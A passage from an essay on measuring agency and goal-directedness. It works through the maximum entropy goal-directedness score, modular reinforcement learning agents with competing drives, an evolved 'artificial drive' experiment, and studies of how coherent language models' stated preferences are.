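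| Adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule never changes |

Goals are the hardest part of agency to measure, because we can find a goal to fit any system. We could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. We could also say that a system values all outcomes equally, and no behavior would count against this. To separate real goals from trivial ones, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

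Even if agency depends on a frame of reference, that does not make it a matter of degree. A property that depends on a frame can be either graded or all-or-nothing. Speed, for example, depends on a frame and comes in degrees. Whether a cup is to the left of a plate depends on which side of the table someone is sitting, but from any one seat the cup is either to the left or not.

We could try to measure degrees of agency by counting the frames in which a system is an agent. Suppose a thermostat is an agent in 30 frames out of 100, and a mouse in 95. The thermostat's score of 0.30 means little unless we have a reason to use those 100 frames, because leaving out 50 of the frames in which it is not an agent would raise its score to 0.60.

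Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. We may be able to predict what a person does much better if we draw her boundary at her skin than at her elbows, which is a reason to prefer the first frame. Abel and colleagues admit it is unclear which principles for choosing frames are defensible, and that they have no formal proof of their claim.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) objects that frame-dependence makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". But a car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and two police officers at the same roadside will still measure the same speed. The objection works only if there is no reason to prefer one frame over another.

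Kagan and colleagues propose a test based on how a system processes information. Under this test, a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes the rules by which it responds to its surroundings. A reflex fails because it has no memory, and a system that always uses its memory in the same way fails too. Passing does not guarantee that a system is an agent. Systems that pass can differ in how many levels they adapt at, so the test sets a threshold but allows degrees above it.

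The test also seems to depend on a frame. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats among systems without memory, but they list "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch only on and off, among systems with memory. There might be a real difference between the two, since a thermostat that switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 shows hysteresis, which is a kind of memory.

Whether a mouse passes the test can depend entirely on how we describe it. If we treat the mouse's hunger as part of its state, the mouse may always follow the same rule, such as going to whatever it needs most, and so fail the test. If we instead treat hunger as the weight the mouse gives to food, its rule changes whenever it eats, so it passes.

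### A score for pursuing a goal

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. If engineers gradually turned a simple machine into an intelligent robot, there would be "no specific threshold at which it becomes an agent", but describing it by its goals would become more and more useful. How useful this is also depends on the situation, since the same robot is just a piece of metal to someone recycling it.

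MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, followed the philosopher Daniel Dennett in asking how useful a goal is for predicting what a system does. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, measures how much better predictions based on a goal are than random guesses.

In their example, a mouse starts between two squares, and one of them has cheese. The mouse can see which one and moves left or right. We can calculate how strongly it pursues the cheese in four steps:

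1. Give the mouse a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Assume that it chooses each direction with a probability proportional to e^(βU). U is the utility of going that way, and β is how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost never misses.
3. Find the β that best predicts what the mouse does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a random guess.

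The result is

score = average of log₂ P(choice) − log₂(1/n)

Here P(choice) is the probability of the mouse's actual choice under the best β, and n is the number of options. The formula in the second step describes choices that are as random as possible for a given rate of success, so it requires no assumption about the mouse beyond its goal.

If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best β is 0.69, because e^0.69 is about 2, e^−0.69 is about 0.5, and 2/2.5 is 0.8. The average base-2 logarithm is then −0.72, compared with −1 for a random guess, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give a score of 0.19.

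| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |

This measure is graded, with a true zero and no threshold. It rises slowly at first, so an improvement from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.03 bits, while one from 90 to 100 per cent adds 0.47 bits.

A higher score doesn't always mean more agency, though. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.28, because a negative β predicts its choices equally well. The score also depends on how many choices we include. Over ten separate choices, a mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time scores 2.8 bits, which is more than a perfect mouse scores for a single choice. MacDermott and colleagues suggest interpreting the score as the amount of evidence that a system pursues a goal, and that evidence builds up with every choice.

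One test of the score used a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. The agent's score fell towards zero as more of its moves became random. Its score for reaching the goal also fell when the goal grew from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The agent still acted perfectly, but reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When a program instead searched for the goal that best explained the agent's moves, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, as if it wanted only those.

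A determined agent and an inert one can also get the same score. The brain-damaged patient on the bench in Corsica could have left at any moment but never did. The goal of being on that bench predicts her behaviour perfectly, so she would get the highest possible score. We could avoid this by allowing only goals she might plausibly have, such as eating or finding shade, but then we would be choosing a frame.

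### Scoring an animal with two goals

An animal's score also depends on how we describe its drives. Suppose an animal chooses between food and water many times. It repeats its last choice 90 per cent of the time, but in the long run it chooses each equally often. Neither the goal of getting food nor the goal of getting water predicts its choices better than chance, so the animal scores 0 for both.

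Now suppose we include the animal's current goal in our description of its state, and assign a utility of 1 to achieving that goal and −1 to getting the other option. If its current goal is whatever it chose last, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time and scores 0.53 bits per choice. The animal and its conflict are the same as before. The hungry and thirsty mice, which made the same choice many times in a row, would show a similar difference in score.

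An animal that always served its greater need could score a full bit per choice, once we include its needs in the description. Its hunger and thirst might favour different spouts every time, so a system can get the highest score even if its drives never agree.

Including the current goal also makes it easier to find goals that aren't there. A faulty switch that stays in its last position 90 per cent of the time scores 0.53 if we call that position its goal. To rule this out, we need evidence of the goal that doesn't come from the choices, such as the brain activity that predicted what the mice would choose. MacDermott and colleagues similarly warn that any system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the highest score for the goal of acting as it does. They therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative, and hope to look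 for goals in a network's internal states instead.

### One learner or four

In a simulation, researchers can build the same animal with and without separate drives. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) did this in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, using animals that needed four resources. Each animal moved around a grid where each resource was most plentiful in a different place, and it could see only the squares next to it. Its internal level of each resource fell slightly with every step, and it had to keep all four levels near a target of 5.

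One kind of animal had a single learner, which received a reward for bringing the four levels closer to their targets overall. The other kind, the modular animal, had a separate learner for each need. Each learner received a reward only for its own need and estimated how much each possible move would help. The animal added these estimates with equal weight and usually took the move with the highest total.

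The single learner and the modular animal each had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. The single learner did better the longer it spent moving partly at random at the start. The modular animal did as well or better with hardly any random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when thirst leads the animal to water, the hunger learner learns what is on the way. Conflict between the drives would then make the animal explore without a built-in drive to do so.

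Halfway through a 30,000-step run, the researchers fixed one level at 20, a value the animals had never encountered. The single learner lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular animal kept them stable.

This difference may come partly from how the researchers calculated the reward. The single learner's reward was the decrease in

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

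where each d is the distance of one level from its target. Suppose one level moves from a distance of 2 to a distance of 1, and the others stay at 1. D falls from 4.36 to 2, so the reward is 2.36. If the fourth level is stuck at a distance of 15, the same improvement earns only 0.03, because 15⁴ is so much larger than the other terms. The separate learner for that need earns 3 in both cases. A single learner whose reward added up the four needs separately would not have this problem, so we would have to test one before giving modularity the credit.

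The later journal article, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports simulations in a variety of environments. Modular animals again explored without instruction, coped well when their environment changed, and could still meet their needs as the number of conflicting needs grew. The article suggests this might explain why people have long described humans as having multiple selves. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, also notes that the modular design improves efficiency in complex environments.

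These simulations are evidence that competing drives can help a system look after itself, at least when it has a good way to combine them. They don't show that the modular animal is an agent and the other is not. Both try to keep the same four levels near their targets, and how well they do so is a matter of degree.

### A drive that nobody specified

Dulberg and colleagues chose each drive's goal in advance. In *Artificial Id*, a September 2026 preprint, Shkolnikov asks whether a useful drive can develop when nobody gives the system a goal. "Drive" here means whatever makes a system continue, stop or change its behaviour in response to its surroundings, which is broader than a disposition to pursue one kind of goal.

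In the experiment, a simulated body moves around a dish that contains food. Each controller has at most 20 adjustable numbers and helps steer the body until its own lifetime runs out, when a mutated copy of a surviving controller replaces it. A controller's lifetime runs down twenty times more slowly while the body is near food, so controllers that keep the body there last longer and have more chances to leave copies. Controllers receive no reward and no information about how much time they have left.

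Shkolnikov tried this in three worlds. In one, an automatic guidance system brought the body close to the food, and the controllers evolved a constant backward push that held it just inside the feeding area without using sensors. In another, the guidance was out of date, and the controllers evolved to use a sensor that detected the direction of the food. In three runs, they kept the body near the food for 68, 74 and 86 per cent of the time. No constant push achieved more than about 41 per cent, and a controller Shkolnikov designed by hand achieved 67 per cent.

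In the last world, Shkolnikov swapped left and right in that sensor halfway through the run. Populations that could no longer evolve then spent less than 1 per cent of their time near the food, because they steered away from it. Populations that could still evolve recovered to more than 41 per cent in all three runs.

It is unclear what the agent is in this experiment. Each controller follows a fixed rule until it expires, so it fails the test that Kagan and colleagues propose. The population does change its rules, and Shkolnikov ascribes agency, in a narrow sense, to the population and the body together. This is a choice about where to draw the agent's boundary, as Abel and colleagues describe. A beetle species that evolves to avoid a new poison also changes its behaviour because some variants last longer than others, so drawing the boundary the same way would make the species an agent,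 though few people would say that it acted.

Shkolnikov's larger proposal is to connect an artificial drive to a language model. The drive would determine what the system keeps pursuing from one task to the next, and the language model would work out how to pursue it. The experiment did not test this, because it included no language model or separate tasks. It also used only one kind of body and only three independent runs for each condition. The controllers had only one need, so the experiment can't show what happens when artificial drives conflict. Shkolnikov cites the work on modular animals as a reason to think a practical version might need several drives.

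### Coherent preferences in language models

A language model learns from text by a huge number of people who want different things, so its preferences might be inconsistent even though nobody gives it separate drives for food and water. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 23 language models, using 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, and presented each pair in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

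Larger models gave more decisive answers. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model's preferences can be decisive but incoherent, so they also looked for circular preferences like the fox's. A model that answered at random would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns are circles. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent.

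They also checked how well a utility function could predict each model's choices. In their version, the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average, which allows for some inconsistency. The probability of choosing x over y is

P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much its utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. Suppose one outcome's average utility is 1 higher than another's. The model should choose the better outcome 92 per cent of the time if σ is 0.5 for both, and 76 per cent if σ is 1 for both. The fit was better for larger models. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) builds on this method to study what language models prefer in education.

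All these measures come in degrees. Mazeika and colleagues compared models that differ in training as well as size, so their claim that value systems have emerged in AI systems doesn't show whether any one model became coherent suddenly. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the results may not apply to the much more capable models of late 2026.

A model whose preferences don't run in circles could still have many competing tendencies that add up to transitive choices, as the fox's drives did in a weighted sum. Combining the answers from both orders of the options can hide another kind of inconsistency. A model that always chose the first option would seem indifferent between the two outcomes, even though it gave a definite answer each time.

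These are also preferences that a model states when asked, and a system can rank outcomes consistently without acting on the ranking. The professor who lost his self-activation could still answer questions sensibly, so his preferences might have looked perfectly coherent on a questionnaire like this one.
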